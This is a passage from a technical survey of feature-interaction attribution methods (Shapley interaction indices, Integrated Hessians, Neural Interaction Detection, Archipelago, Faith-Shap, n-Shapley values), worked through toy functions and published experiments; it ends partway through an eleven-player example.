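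For house prices, Dhamdhere and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on the Boston housing data. The data cover 506 places with 13 features each, and they used 385 places for training and the rest for testing. Most of the influential pairs had interactions of the opposite sign to their main effects. For example, when the predicted price was below average, the main effects were negative and the pair's score was positive. They interpret such features as substitutes and suspect that correlations between the features are the cause. Their terms are inconsistent, because they call the same pattern "complementarity" in the sentence about the singers.

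The reading comprehension model was QANet, which searches a paragraph for the answer to a question. The questions came from SQuAD, a standard collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Earlier analyses had tested whether such models ignore important words in the question. Pair scores can also show which words in the paragraph a question word connects to. In one example, "percentage" in the question interacted with "percent" in the paragraph, and in another, "total touchdowns" interacted with the same words in the paragraph. These are two selected examples, with no count of how often such matches appear and no check of whether they are missing when the model answers wrongly.

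The closed form requires the model's output on exponentially many maskings. The house-price forest has 13 features, so it needs 8,192 outputs, which is feasible. The sentences and paragraphs needed too many. Dhamdhere and colleagues mention sampling random orderings to reduce the computation, but in their experiments they first ran Integrated Gradients to find a small set of influential words and then computed interactions only within that set.

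Interactions that involved a word outside the set could not appear in the results. The selection can also remove the very words that matter for interactions. In the exclusive or, where Integrated Gradients gave two active features the same attributions as two inactive ones, such a filter would discard both features, along with their interaction, before anyone computed the interaction index. The large scores in the sentiment table therefore come from interactions among words that already had influence on their own, and they do not show how many other interactions the network contains.

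## Pairwise and group detection built for neural networks, 2017–2021

The Shapley, Banzhaf and Shapley-Taylor indices use only a model's outputs on masked inputs. With a neural network, one can also read the weights and compute the slope of the output at any input. Neural Interaction Detection (2017) uses the weights, and Integrated Hessians (2020) uses the slopes. Archipelago (2020) uses outputs on masked inputs, but it tests only pairs and builds larger groups from the pairs that interact. The experiments used networks that are small by 2026 standards, so the reported scores are mainly of historical interest.

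### Interactions that contain smaller interactions

Neural Interaction Detection and Archipelago use the same definition of interaction, which comes from statistics. A group of features interacts if the function can't be written as a sum of parts that each leave out at least one member of the group. In x₁x₂ + sin(x₂ + x₃ + x₄), features 1 and 2 interact, and so do features 2, 3 and 4, but features 1 and 3 do not. Every smaller group inside an interacting group also interacts.

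For a value function, this means that a group interacts if it, or any larger group containing it, has a non-zero Möbius coefficient. Every pair in the four-feature AND therefore interacts, even though the pairs' own coefficients are all zero. Pairs are a useful first test for larger interactions because if two features don't interact, no larger interaction contains both.

### Neural Interaction Detection

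A feedforward network passes its input through layers of hidden units. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. The most common such function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The output is a weighted sum of the last layer's units, so features can interact only if they affect the same hidden unit.

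Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, therefore look for first-layer units in which all members of a group have large weights. The strength of a group S at unit u is

z(u) · the smallest |w(u, i)| among the features i in S,

where w(u, i) is the weight of feature i in unit u. The factor z(u) measures the unit's influence on the output. To compute it, multiply the absolute weights along each path from the unit to the output and add up the results. This gives an upper limit on how fast the output can change with the unit. The smallest weight in the group ensures that the strength is zero if any member has no connection to the unit. Tsang and colleagues tried six kinds of average in this place, and the minimum recovered the most true interactions on their test functions.

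To rank groups of any size without testing all of them, the method sorts the features by absolute weight at each first-layer unit and takes the top two, the top three, and so on up to all n as candidate groups. It then adds up the strengths of identical candidates from different units. A first layer of 500 units with 1,000 features produces at most 499,500 candidates, out of about 2^1000 possible groups.

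A small network that computes the AND of four features shows why large groups can rank highest. Suppose it has two ReLU units, A with the weights 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and B with the same weights in reverse order. Both units add the constant −2.7, and the network multiplies each unit's result by 5/7 and sums them. Each unit is active only when all four features are present, and the output is then 1.

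| Group | Strength at A | Strength at B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 0.64 | not proposed | 0.64 |
| {3, 4} | not proposed | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 0.57 | not proposed | 0.57 |
| {2, 3, 4} | not proposed | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The full group is the weakest candidate at each unit, but it ranks first because it is the only candidate the two units share. The method then drops the smaller groups inside it as redundant.

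The ranking doesn't show where the true interactions end, so Tsang and colleagues find a cutoff by training a second model. This model sums the outputs of small networks, one for each feature and one for each top-ranked group. They add groups until it predicts held-out data as well as the original network.

### Results and failures of the weight-based method

The main test used ten functions of ten features, with 30,000 data points for each function. The score was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen interacting pair ranks above a randomly chosen non-interacting pair, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Neural Interaction Detection averaged 0.92. Additive Groves, which compares tree models with and without a given interaction, averaged 0.87, and three older statistical methods averaged between 0.70 and 0.76.

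These scores depend on how the network was trained. One version had separate small networks to model the effects of single features, so that the main network would not have to. This raised the AUC on one function from 0.85 to 0.996, but lowered it on another from 0.98 to 0.70. The second function contained the term √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²), which three separate curves can approximate fairly well. The network had learned those curves instead, so its weights no longer showed the interaction.

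On real data, the method found that longitude and latitude interact in predicting Californian house prices. For a task that separates the letters A–M from N–Z, it detected a single interaction among all 16 input features. This second result is less certain, because the method often mistakes linked pairs for one large group. Tsang and colleagues report that functions like x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, where only pairs have non-zero coefficients, often come out as one interaction among three features.

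The method can also report interactions that don't exist. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) equals x₁ + x₂, which has no interaction, but the method reports one because both units have large weights on both features. Tsang and colleagues consider exact cancellation of this kind unlikely in a trained network.

A more serious problem is that the method misses interactions that arise only in later layers. If feature 1 enters one first-layer unit, feature 2 enters another, and the two units meet in the second layer, the method gives the pair a strength of zero. *Detection of Interacting Variables for Generalized Linear Models via Neural Networks* (2022), which applied the method to improve simpler statistical models, lists its focus on the first layer as a limitation. The paper adds that the strengths have no common scale across networks, and that there is no significance test for whether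 a strength is large enough to matter.

Janizek and colleagues object that two networks can compute the same function and still get different scores. The four-feature AND is an example, under the variant of the method that scores every pair. In a network with a single unit, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3), all six pairs get a strength of 1. In the two-unit network above, features 1 and 4 get a strength of 1 and features 2 and 3 get 1.14, although all four features play the same role in the function.

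Neural Interaction Detection has no limit on group size, but its scores describe the network as a whole, so they can't explain a single prediction. The scores are never negative and don't refer to any particular input, so they don't satisfy completeness, which would require them to add up to a change in the output.

### Integrated Gradients applied to itself

Integrated Hessians does explain single predictions. It builds on Integrated Gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). For an input x and a baseline x′, the Integrated Gradients score of feature i is

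φ(i) = (x_i − x′_i) · the integral from α = 0 to 1 of ∂f/∂x_i at the point x′ + α(x − x′).

The integral is the average slope of the output f with respect to feature i along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Multiplying this slope by the change in the feature gives that feature's share of the total change in output, and the shares add up to f(x) − f(x′). The 2017 paper claimed that its axioms determine this method uniquely, but others later found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of axioms that determine the method uniquely within a class of methods.

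Sundararajan, Taly and Yan wrote that they had not addressed interactions between features. Janizek and colleagues measured these interactions by applying Integrated Gradients to feature i's score, φ(i), which is itself a differentiable function of the input. The result, Γ(i, j), is the part of φ(i) due to feature j.

To derive it for two different features, first differentiate φ(i) with respect to x_j. Changing x_j by one unit moves the point x′ + α(x − x′) by α in that direction, which puts a factor α into the integral:

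∂φ(i)/∂x_j = (x_i − x′_i) · the integral from α = 0 to 1 of α · ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j at x′ + α(x − x′).

Integrated Gradients now averages this slope over the points x′ + β(x − x′), with β from 0 to 1, and multiplies it by x_j − x′_j. At each of these points, feature i has covered only the fraction β of its distance from the baseline, so the first factor shrinks to β(x_i − x′_i). The inner line shrinks by the same fraction. The pair score is therefore

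Γ(i, j) = (x_i − x′_i)(x_j − x′_j) · ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j dα dβ, where the second derivative is evaluated at x′ + αβ(x − x′).

The method is named after the Hessian, the table of a function's second derivatives. A feature's score with itself, Γ(i, i), has an additional term with the first derivative and serves as its main effect. For a fixed i, the scores Γ(i, j) over all j, including i, add up to φ(i). All the scores together add up to f(x) − f(x′), so completeness holds if each pair counts twice, once as Γ(i, j) and once as Γ(j, i). On the product x₁x₂x₃x₄, a smooth version of the four-feature AND, the method gives 1/16 to each single feature and 1/8 to each pair, the same as applying the Shapley value twice.

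The scores stop at pairs. Janizek and colleagues mention that repeating the procedure would reach larger groups, but they do not pursue it.

### Why ReLU networks need smoothing

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero within each piece and undefined at the kinks where pieces meet. The second-derivative formula, applied directly to ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3), would therefore give every pair a score of 0, even though this function computes the four-feature AND on masked inputs and is nonzero only when all four features are present.

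Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with a smooth curve, the softplus,

softplus(x) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βx)),

where β is now a sharpness setting. (Their preprint prints −βx in the exponent, which would turn the curve around.) The curve approaches the ReLU as β grows, and the trained weights stay as they are. A lower β makes the integral easier to compute, because the slopes change more gradually. For a network with one layer, Janizek and colleagues derived a bound in which the number of points needed grows with β². In practice they needed fewer than 300 points, and often about 50. Language models such as DistilBERT already use a smooth function and need no replacement.

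For the AND network with a very sharp softplus, Integrated Hessians gives each pair a total of about 0.11 across its two entries, compared with 0.125 for the product x₁x₂x₃x₄. The two functions have the same outputs on all sixteen maskings, so every index based on masked outputs gives them identical scores. Integrated Hessians also depends on how the network behaves between the baseline and the input, where real inputs may never lie.

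Because the method relies on the straight line, it can also miss interactions between two features. One example is ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5), with a baseline of zeros and an input where both features equal 1. Feature 1 alone raises the output to 0.5, and adding feature 2 brings it back to 0, so the pair has a Möbius coefficient of −0.5. On the straight line, however, the two features are always equal, so the unit never activates. If a sharp softplus replaces the ReLU, all the scores are close to zero. They still satisfy completeness, because the output is the same at both ends of the line.

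### Tests and applications of Integrated Hessians

Janizek and colleagues generated data with ten features and a label that was a weighted sum of 20 pairwise interactions. They used random noise to disrupt the label terms for the pairs each method ranked highest, then retrained the network. A good ranking makes the error rise quickly. In the main text, they claim that Integrated Hessians beat every other method for all five types of interaction they tried. According to the appendix, it only matched a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index, though with much less computation. They estimated that the sampled index would take about 1,000 hours to explain 1,000 inputs with 500 features each.

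A second test with five features compared the rankings with the true interactions in each input. These are the rank correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Method | Products of two features | Minimum or maximum of two features |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 0.991 | 0.313 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.992 | 0.271 |
| Second derivatives at the input only | 0.008 | −0.086 |

The last row shows why averaging over the line matters. Even the two best methods ranked interactions poorly for minimum and maximum functions. The true interactions in both tests were all between pairs, so the results can't show how the method handles larger ones.

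When DistilBERT classified film reviews, "painfully" had a negative score but a large positive interaction with "funny" in the phrase "painfully funny". Negative adjectives also interacted positively with one another in "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie". The model already classified "a bad movie" as negative with 99.8% confidence, so each further adjective added little. The positive pair scores correct for this overlap and do not indicate positive sentiment.

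The medical example used 12,362 measurements of how leukaemia patients' cancer cells responded to pairs of drugs. Venetoclax was the most important feature in the network, but its score varied widely between samples. Integrated Hessians traced part of this variation to the second drug. Venetoclax and Artemisinin, for example, had a strong negative interaction, which agreed with separate data. This interaction was more negative in patients with higher activity in a group of cancer genes. Janizek and colleagues caution that such scores describe the network and not necessarily the biology, because the network may have learned a confounded relationship.

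### Archipelago

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, separate the detection of interactions from their scores. The detection part tests every pair in two contexts, one with all other features present and one with all of them masked. Up to a scaling factor, which they set to 1 for text and images, the strength of a pair is

½ · ((Δ_ij v(N without i and j))² + (Δ_ij v(∅))²).

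Testing all pairs of n features takes at most n² + n + 2 model outputs, or 10,102 for 100 features. Squaring the terms prevents the cancellation that gives every pair in the three-feature majority function a Shapley interaction score of 0, so those pairs have a strength of 1 under this measure.

Next, the method merges pairs that share a feature. If a interacts with b, and b with c, the three form one group. A feature that interacts with nothing stays alone. Each resulting group S then receives a single score,

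v(S) − v(∅),

which is the output with only that group present minus the output with everything masked.

In the four-feature AND, two features interact only when the other two are present, so all six pairs have a strength of 1/2. Merging them gives the group of all four features, with a score of 1, the whole output. The method can therefore report an interaction among four features even though it tests only pairs. This depends on testing each pair with the other features present, because every pair would have a strength of 0 if the other features were only ever masked.

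The scores are complete if the groups don't overlap and no interaction crosses from one group to another. In practice, though, a user has to decide which pairs count, and Tsang and colleagues keep only the top three in their text examples. In the AND of four features, all six pairs are tied. Of the 20 ways to pick three of them, 16 connect all four features, but the other four each form a triangle that leaves one feature out. The group of three and the remaining feature then both score 0, so the explanation doesn't account for the output of 1.

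Merging has the same weakness as the weight-based method. In x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, the pairs share x₂, so Archipelago merges them into one group of three, although no effect involves all three features.

### What the two contexts leave out

Tsang and colleagues assume that the contexts between the two extremes can be ignored. They reason that a real word has no special interaction with a meaningless filler token, so interactions that need a particular mix of present and masked features should be rare. But a single ReLU unit can break this assumption. The table shows three units whose four input features are each 0 or 1.

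| Function | Pair's derivative with 0, 1 and 2 others present | Strength in Archipelago | Shapley interaction index, each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 1) | 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2) | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3), the AND | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

In the middle function, two features interact only when exactly one of the others is present. Archipelago finds no interacting pairs and leaves the features separate. Each scores 0, while the output on the full input is 2.

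Tsang and colleagues tested the effect of averaging over more contexts by adding randomly chosen ones for BERT, a language model, and ResNet152, an image classifier. The second context changed the list of top pairs considerably, but later ones changed it much less, which is some support for stopping at two. Part of this stability comes from the averaging, though, because two of the three contexts in the average stay the same when a third is added.

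### Comparisons with the other measures

On functions of 40 features built from ANDs of up to 20 features, Archipelago ranked the interacting pairs perfectly (AUC 1.0). The Shapley interaction index, Shapley-Taylor and Neural Interaction Detection scored between 0.48 and 0.56, which is close to chance. Tsang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose functions to suit the two contexts Archipelago uses. The comparison is also weak evidence about the Shapley interaction index itself. Computed exactly, the index ranks the pairs in an AND of 20 features perfectly, because it gives each of them a positive score and unrelated pairs 0. Forty features have too many subsets to enumerate, so the failure most likely comes from sampling, which seldom produces a context where the other 18 features are all present.

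For language, Tsang and colleagues compared scores for phrases in film reviews with human ratings of the same phrases. Archipelago's scores correlated with the ratings at 0.836, compared with 0.286 for Shapley-Taylor, 0.128 for Integrated Hessians and −0.018 for the Shapley interaction index. But people had rated the sentiment of whole phrases, which only Archipelago's score measures. In the earlier example, Archipelago gives the phrase "not good" a score of −2, while the interaction between its words is −4. For "bad" and "awful", the phrase is negative but the interaction is positive, because the words overlap in meaning. Tsang and colleagues call interaction scores uninterpretable for this reason, but the two scores measure different things, and a strongly negative phrase score doesn't show whether the words interact.

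Recent work still uses Archipelago for comparison. *H-Sets* (2026), which finds groups of interacting features in image classifiers, ran Archipelago's original code with the number of groups fixed at five. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, cites Archipelago and Neural Interaction Detection as detectors for neural networks, but uses Shapley-based measures and an older statistical one in its experimental comparison. Integrated Gradients remains a standard method for single features, and Sarpong and Commey treat it as the main example of methods that follow a path from the baseline to the input.

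## Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values, 2022–2023

Shapley-Taylor scores are complete, but the scores of groups below the size limit don't use the model's outputs on most maskings. In 2022, two papers proposed complete measures that use the outputs on all maskings for every score. Tsai and colleagues define Faith-Shap as the scores that best predict the model's outputs on masked inputs. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, define n-Shapley values, which keep the Shapley interaction index for the largest groups and correct the scores of smaller groups so that the measure is complete.

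### The Shapley value as a best fit

The Shapley value has a second description that doesn't mention orderings. Give each feature a score, and predict the output on a masked input by adding the scores of the visible features to v(∅). With only n scores for 2^n outputs, most predictions will be somewhat wrong. Abraham Charnes and colleagues proved in 1988 that the Shapley values minimise the weighted squared error

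the sum, over all groups S, of μ(S) · (v(S) − v(∅) − the scores of the features in S)²,

if the weights are

μ(S) = (n − 1) / (C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)).

This formula would divide by zero for the empty and the full group, so these two groups get an infinite weight. The prediction for them therefore has to be exact, which is the same as requiring completeness. KernelSHAP, a popular program for estimating Shapley values, solves the same problem on a random sample of maskings.

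Inputs that are almost complete or almost empty count most. All maskings with s visible features have a combined weight of (n − 1) / (s(n − s)). For eleven features, this weight is 1 when one or ten are visible and 1/3 when five or six are.

Other weights would violate the dummy condition. Suppose a model of three features outputs 1 if features 1 and 2 are both present, and feature 3 does nothing. The weights above count all six partial maskings equally, and the best complete fit gives the features scores of 1/2, 1/2 and 0. If maskings with two visible features counted double, the scores would be 5/9, 5/9 and −1/9, giving feature 3 a negative score though it has no effect.

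*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) describes the fit as a projection. Among all additive functions with the right total, the one built from the Shapley values is closest to v. Adding terms for pairs and larger groups enlarges the set of candidate functions, so the best fit is at least as close to v as before.

### The same fit with larger groups

Faith-Shap adds these terms, so it predicts the output on a masked input as v(∅) plus the scores of all fully visible groups of at most k features. The weights stay the same. Tsai and colleagues call this criterion faithfulness. When k = n, the predictions are exact and the scores are the Möbius coefficients.

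For the four-feature AND at k = 2, the fit settles the choice that completeness left open in 4p + 6q = 1, where p is the score of each single feature and q that of each pair. The predicted output is p with one visible feature, 2p + q with two and 3p + 3q with three. Substituting q = (1 − 4p)/6 turns the last two into 4p/3 + 1/6 and p + 1/2. The correct output is 0 in all three cases, and the combined weights are 1, 3/4 and 1, so the error is

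p² + 3/4 · (4p/3 + 1/6)² + (p + 1/2)².

Its slope is zero when 10p/3 + 2/3 = 0. Each single feature therefore scores −1/5, and each pair scores 3/10. The table compares the resulting predictions with those of other complete measures.

| Scores used for the prediction | 1 visible | 2 visible | 3 visible | 4 visible | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value (k = 1) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.813 |
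| Shapley-Taylor (k = 2) | 0 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.271 |
| n-Shapley values (k = 2) | −1/4 | −1/6 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.146 |
| Faith-Shap (k = 2) | −1/5 | −1/10 | 3/10 | 1 | 0.138 |
| Correct output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

On the AND, Shapley-Taylor is exact when one feature is visible but predicts half the full output when three are. By definition, its scores reproduce v on the full input and on every masking with fewer than k visible features, but they are not fitted to the other maskings. Faith-Shap spreads the error over maskings of all sizes. Its total error is half that of Shapley-Taylor, but it predicts some negative outputs, which the AND never produces.

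### Why the weights are unique

Tsai and colleagues consider all measures that come from a fit of this kind with positive, finite weights on the partial maskings. They prove that exactly one satisfies linearity, symmetry, completeness and the dummy condition. Every such fit satisfies linearity. Symmetry requires the weight of a group to depend only on its size, and completeness requires infinite weight on the empty and full groups. The dummy condition then rules out all weights except those of the Shapley value.

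Without completeness, the other three conditions allow a family of measures with two free parameters, provided all weights are finite. These parameters are the total weight of the groups that contain a given feature and the total weight of the groups that contain a given pair.

Shapley-Taylor and n-Shapley values satisfy the same four conditions, and the theorem excludes them because they are not best fits in this sense. It doesn't show that Shapley-Taylor is wrong. Faithfulness singles out Faith-Shap, just as the interaction distribution axiom singles out Shapley-Taylor. Tsai and colleagues find faithfulness more natural, since the Shapley value already has this property. That is a good reason to prefer Faith-Shap for predicting masked outputs, but a weaker one if a single word's score is meant to measure what the word does by itself.

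### The closed form

The best fit has an explicit formula in the Möbius coefficients. The Faith-Shap score of a group S is a(S) plus

Faith-Shap scores a group S of at most k features as a(S) + (−1)^(k − |S|) · |S| / (k + |S|) · C(k, |S|) · Σ [C(|T| − 1, k) / C(|T| + k − 1, k + |S|)] · a(T), where the sum runs over all groups T that contain S and have more than k features, and a(T) is the Möbius coefficient of T.

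For a single feature of the AND at k = 2, this gives −1 · 1/3 · 2 · 3/10 = −1/5, as before. *TT-FSI* (2026), a method for computing the scores, calls the second part a correction term. If the value function is k-additive, the correction is zero and each group's score is its Möbius coefficient. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) starts from the same formula to compute the scores for decision trees.

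The factor (−1)^(k − |S|) makes the correction change sign with group size. A positive interaction among more than k features raises the scores of groups with k members, lowers those of groups with k − 1, and keeps alternating as groups get smaller. Faith-Shap therefore distributes such interactions across groups of every size up to k, while Shapley-Taylor assigns them only to groups of exactly k.

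For groups of exactly k features, Faith-Shap is an average of discrete derivatives, like the older indices. For a pair in a game of four features, contexts of 0, 1 and 2 other features have total weights of 3/10, 4/10 and 3/10. The Shapley interaction index weights the three sizes equally, and Shapley-Taylor favours the small ones. On the diagonal of the cube, where every feature is present with probability t, the pair's score is the integral of 6t(1 − t) times the derivative. This weight is largest halfway between the empty and the full input. For the AND of all four features, the derivative is t², so the score is the integral of 6t(1 − t)t², which is 6 · (1/4 − 1/5) = 3/10.

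### Faith-Banzhaf

If every masking has the same weight, including the empty and the full one, the best fit is the Faith-Banzhaf index. Peter Hammer and Ron Holzman studied this approximation in 1992, and Grabisch and others extended it in 2000. Tsai and colleagues show that Faith-Banzhaf is the only faithful measure that satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy condition and the merging property of the Banzhaf index. Its scores match those of the Banzhaf interaction index for groups of exactly k features, but not for smaller groups.

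Faith-Banzhaf weights all maskings equally. It therefore doesn't have to match the output exactly on the full and fully masked inputs, so it isn't complete. On the AND at k = 2, each single feature scores −1/4, each pair 1/4 and the empty group 3/16. These scores give a prediction of 3/16 − 4/4 + 6/4 = 11/16 for the full input, where the output is 1, and 3/16 for the fully masked input, where the output is 0. This may be acceptable if the aim is to approximate the model on a typical random masking. But the fit gives no extra weight to the input being explained, which for larger n is one of very many maskings.

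### n-Shapley values

Bordt and von Luxburg start from the scores of the Shapley interaction index, which add up to too much. Their limit n is the size limit k here, and later papers call the corrected scores k-SII. The correction goes up one size at a time. At limit 1 the scores are the Shapley values. For each further limit k, groups of exactly k features receive their score I(S) from the Shapley interaction index, and every smaller group S changes by

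B(k − |S|) · the sum of I(T) over all groups T of exactly k features that contain S.

The factors B are the Bernoulli numbers, which begin with B(0) = 1, B(1) = −1/2, B(2) = 1/6, B(3) = 0 and B(4) = −1/30.

In the AND, each pair has an interaction score of 1/3, and each feature belongs to three pairs. At k = 2, each feature's own score therefore changes from 1/4 to 1/4 − 1/2 · 3 · 1/3 = −1/4. The four single-feature scores then sum to −1 and the six pair scores to 2, for a total of 1. These single-feature scores are the main effects that Dhamdhere and colleagues defined.

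The Bernoulli numbers are the only factors that keep the total constant. Adding a new pair's score raises the total by that score, and subtracting half of it from each of the two members lowers the total by the same amount. For a new group of three, the changes, as multiples of its score, are 1 for the group, −1/2 for each of its three pairs and 1/6 for each of its three members, which sum to 1 − 3/2 + 1/2 = 0. The changes cancel in the same way for groups of every size. The software library shapiq has a function for this conversion.

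Bordt and von Luxburg also give a formula in Möbius coefficients, but its printed version has an error and yields 1/12 for the single features of the AND. The recursive definition implies the correct one, in which the score of S is a(S) plus, for each group T larger than k that contains S, a(T) times

the sum, for j from 0 to k − |S|, of C(m, j) · B(j) / (m − j + 1), where m = |T| − |S|.

The printed formula has C(k − |S|, j) in place of C(m, j).

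n-Shapley values are not far from a best fit either. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *KernelSHAP-IQ*, proved that the pair scores of the Shapley interaction index solve a weighted least-squares problem of their own, and they conjectured the same for larger groups after numerical checks. The AND shows how this is compatible with the uniqueness of Faith-Shap. If only the maskings with one or three visible features counted, the error would be p² + (p + 1/2)², which is smallest at p = −1/4, the n-Shapley score. Tsai and colleagues exclude this weighting because it gives the maskings with two visible features no weight at all.

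Fumagalli and colleagues also show that the prediction at k = 2 equals the prediction of the Shapley values minus half the interaction score of every pair that the masking splits, with one member visible and the other masked. On the AND with one visible feature, this gives 1/4 − 1/2 · 3 · 1/3 = −1/4. The full input splits no pair, so the total stays the same. They object that Faith-Shap's scores at one limit have no simple relation to those at another, and they prefer a measure built up step by step from scores independent of k.

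### Models that are sums of small parts

A generalized additive model of order k is a sum of functions that each depend on at most k features. Statisticians use orders 1 and 2 because people can plot and inspect the parts. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap with limit k give the same scores for such a model, and that these scores are a valid decomposition of the model into its parts. In all three measures, a group's score is its own Möbius coefficient plus multiples of the coefficients of groups with more than k features, and those coefficients are zero in a model of order k. The measures differ only in how they handle interactions among more than k features.

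The result holds if the replacement values for masked features do not depend on the visible features, but it can fail if they are conditional averages. Take the model x₁ + x₂, where both features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 1/2, and explain the input (1, 1). If only feature 1 is visible, the conditional average of feature 2 is 1/2, so the output is 1.5. The output is also 1.5 if only feature 2 is visible. The full output is 2, so the pair has a Möbius coefficient of 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −1. This interaction comes from the correlation in the data, since the model only adds the two features.

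To check the case k = 1, Bordt and von Luxburg trained an additive model without interactions to predict from census data whether Californians commute for more than 20 minutes. KernelSHAP's estimates of one feature's Shapley values lay almost exactly on the curve the model had learned for that feature.

They also tested the scores on a checkerboard function, which alternates between 0 and 1 from cell to cell and consists of one interaction among a chosen number of features. They estimated each v(S) by averaging over random replacement values. With enough samples, they could measure an interaction among three features precisely. With seven features, they could detect the interaction reliably but not measure it precisely, using up to a million samples. Too few samples also produced false interactions among smaller groups. On real data, some interactions among four or five features disappeared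 when they raised the number of samples from 500 to 5,000.

### Scores that change sign with k

The next table shows the scores for the four-feature AND at every size limit k. The group of four has its own score only at k = 4, where it receives the whole output of 1.

| Measure | Group | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | each single | 1/4 | −1/5 | 1/20 | 0 |
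| | each pair | – | 3/10 | −1/5 | 0 |
| | each group of three | – | – | 1/2 | 0 |
| n-Shapley values | each single | 1/4 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| | each pair | – | 1/3 | −1/6 | 0 |
| | each group of three | – | – | 1/2 | 0 |

In the column for k = 2, each feature has a negative score to compensate for the pair scores, which would otherwise make the predicted output too high. No feature of the AND lowers the output on any masking. At k = 3, the pairs have negative scores to compensate for the scores of triples, so these negative scores don't show that two features of the AND interfere with each other.

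The change of sign shows that the model has interactions. If a value function is k-additive, its scores at limit k are the Möbius coefficients, and they stay the same at every higher limit. So if a score changes between k = 2 and k = 3, some interaction must involve more than two features, provided that the scores are exact rather than noisy estimates. But a score can also stay the same when the model has interactions larger than the limit. For example, the n-Shapley score of a single feature is 0 at both k = 3 and k = 4, although the interaction among four features receives its own score only at k = 4.

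If each group's score is divided equally among its members, the total credit each feature receives does not change with k. For Faith-Shap on the AND, the total at k = 2 is −1/5 + 3 · 3/20 = 1/4, which is the Shapley value. At k = 3 it is 1/20 − 3/10 + 1/2, also 1/4. *PolySHAP* (2026) proves that weighted fits with interaction terms preserve the Shapley values. Bordt and von Luxburg state the property for n-Shapley values and use it to plot them.

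If each group's score is divided equally among its members, every feature's total is its Shapley value. This follows from the four conditions that all complete measures here share. In the unanimity game on a group T, only groups inside T have non-zero scores. The features in T play the same role and the scores sum to 1, so each feature in T receives 1/|T|, which is its Shapley value in that game. Linearity extends the result to every value function. A change in a feature's individual score therefore moves credit between the feature and the groups that contain it, while its overall share stays the same.

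Fumagalli and colleagues explain the predicted price of a property in San Francisco. At k = 1, longitude and latitude both have positive scores. At k = 2, the score of latitude falls to near zero, and the pair of coordinates accounts for the effect on the price. This is plausible because a latitude alone doesn't identify a city. But the score of latitude still depends on the limit, and allowing a third feature in the group could change it again.

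### "Never forgot" and other film reviews

Tsai and colleagues applied Faith-Shap at k = 2, which limits groups to pairs of words, to a version of BERT that classifies film reviews. The model read the first two sentences of each review and predicted the probability that the review was positive, with an accuracy of 82% on test data. The researchers masked words by deleting them and used 4,000 maskings per review.

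| Words | Prediction for the review | Score of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| "Never" and "forgot" | positive | 0.818 |
| "only" and "good" | negative | −0.375 |
| "headache" and "instead" | negative | 0.396 |
| "appalling" and "waste" | negative | 0.357 |
| "blown" and "away" | positive | 0.283 |

In the first review, "Never" scores −0.163 and "forgot" −0.254, but with their interaction included, the two words together contribute about 0.40. In the appendix, "appalling" scores −0.251 and "waste" −0.345, while the pair scores 0.257 because the words are redundant. The three scores sum to −0.339, about as negative as "waste" alone.

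"Never" and "forgot" may have negative scores because both words often appear in complaints. But a strong positive interaction among three or more words would also lower single-word scores at k = 2, as it does for the AND function. One could distinguish between these explanations by running the model on "forgot" alone and comparing the output with that for an empty text.

Some caution is warranted about the exact numbers. Tsai and colleagues fitted the scores with the lasso, a form of regression that shrinks small coefficients to zero, so they are not pure Faith-Shap scores. The paper's appendix also gives different values for some of the same pairs, such as −0.243 for "only" and "good", though the score for "Never" and "forgot" is the same in both places.

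Shapley-Taylor and the Shapley interaction index also ranked the pair "Never" and "forgot" first, with scores of 1.077 and 1.166 respectively. The three measures generally found similar pairs. For this review, Integrated Hessians gave its highest score to the interaction of "this" with itself, and in other reviews it gave high scores to punctuation marks. Tsai and colleagues see Faith-Shap's main advantage in its scores for single words, because Shapley-Taylor scores a single word only by comparing a text containing just that word with an empty one. These examples illustrate that point, but we can't tell from them which scores are right, because nobody knows the true interactions inside BERT.

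### Eleven players

For a case with known interactions, Tsai and colleagues imagine eleven people who work on a task. A person working alone achieves nothing. A team of s people, with s at least 2, earns

s − p · s(s − 1)/2.

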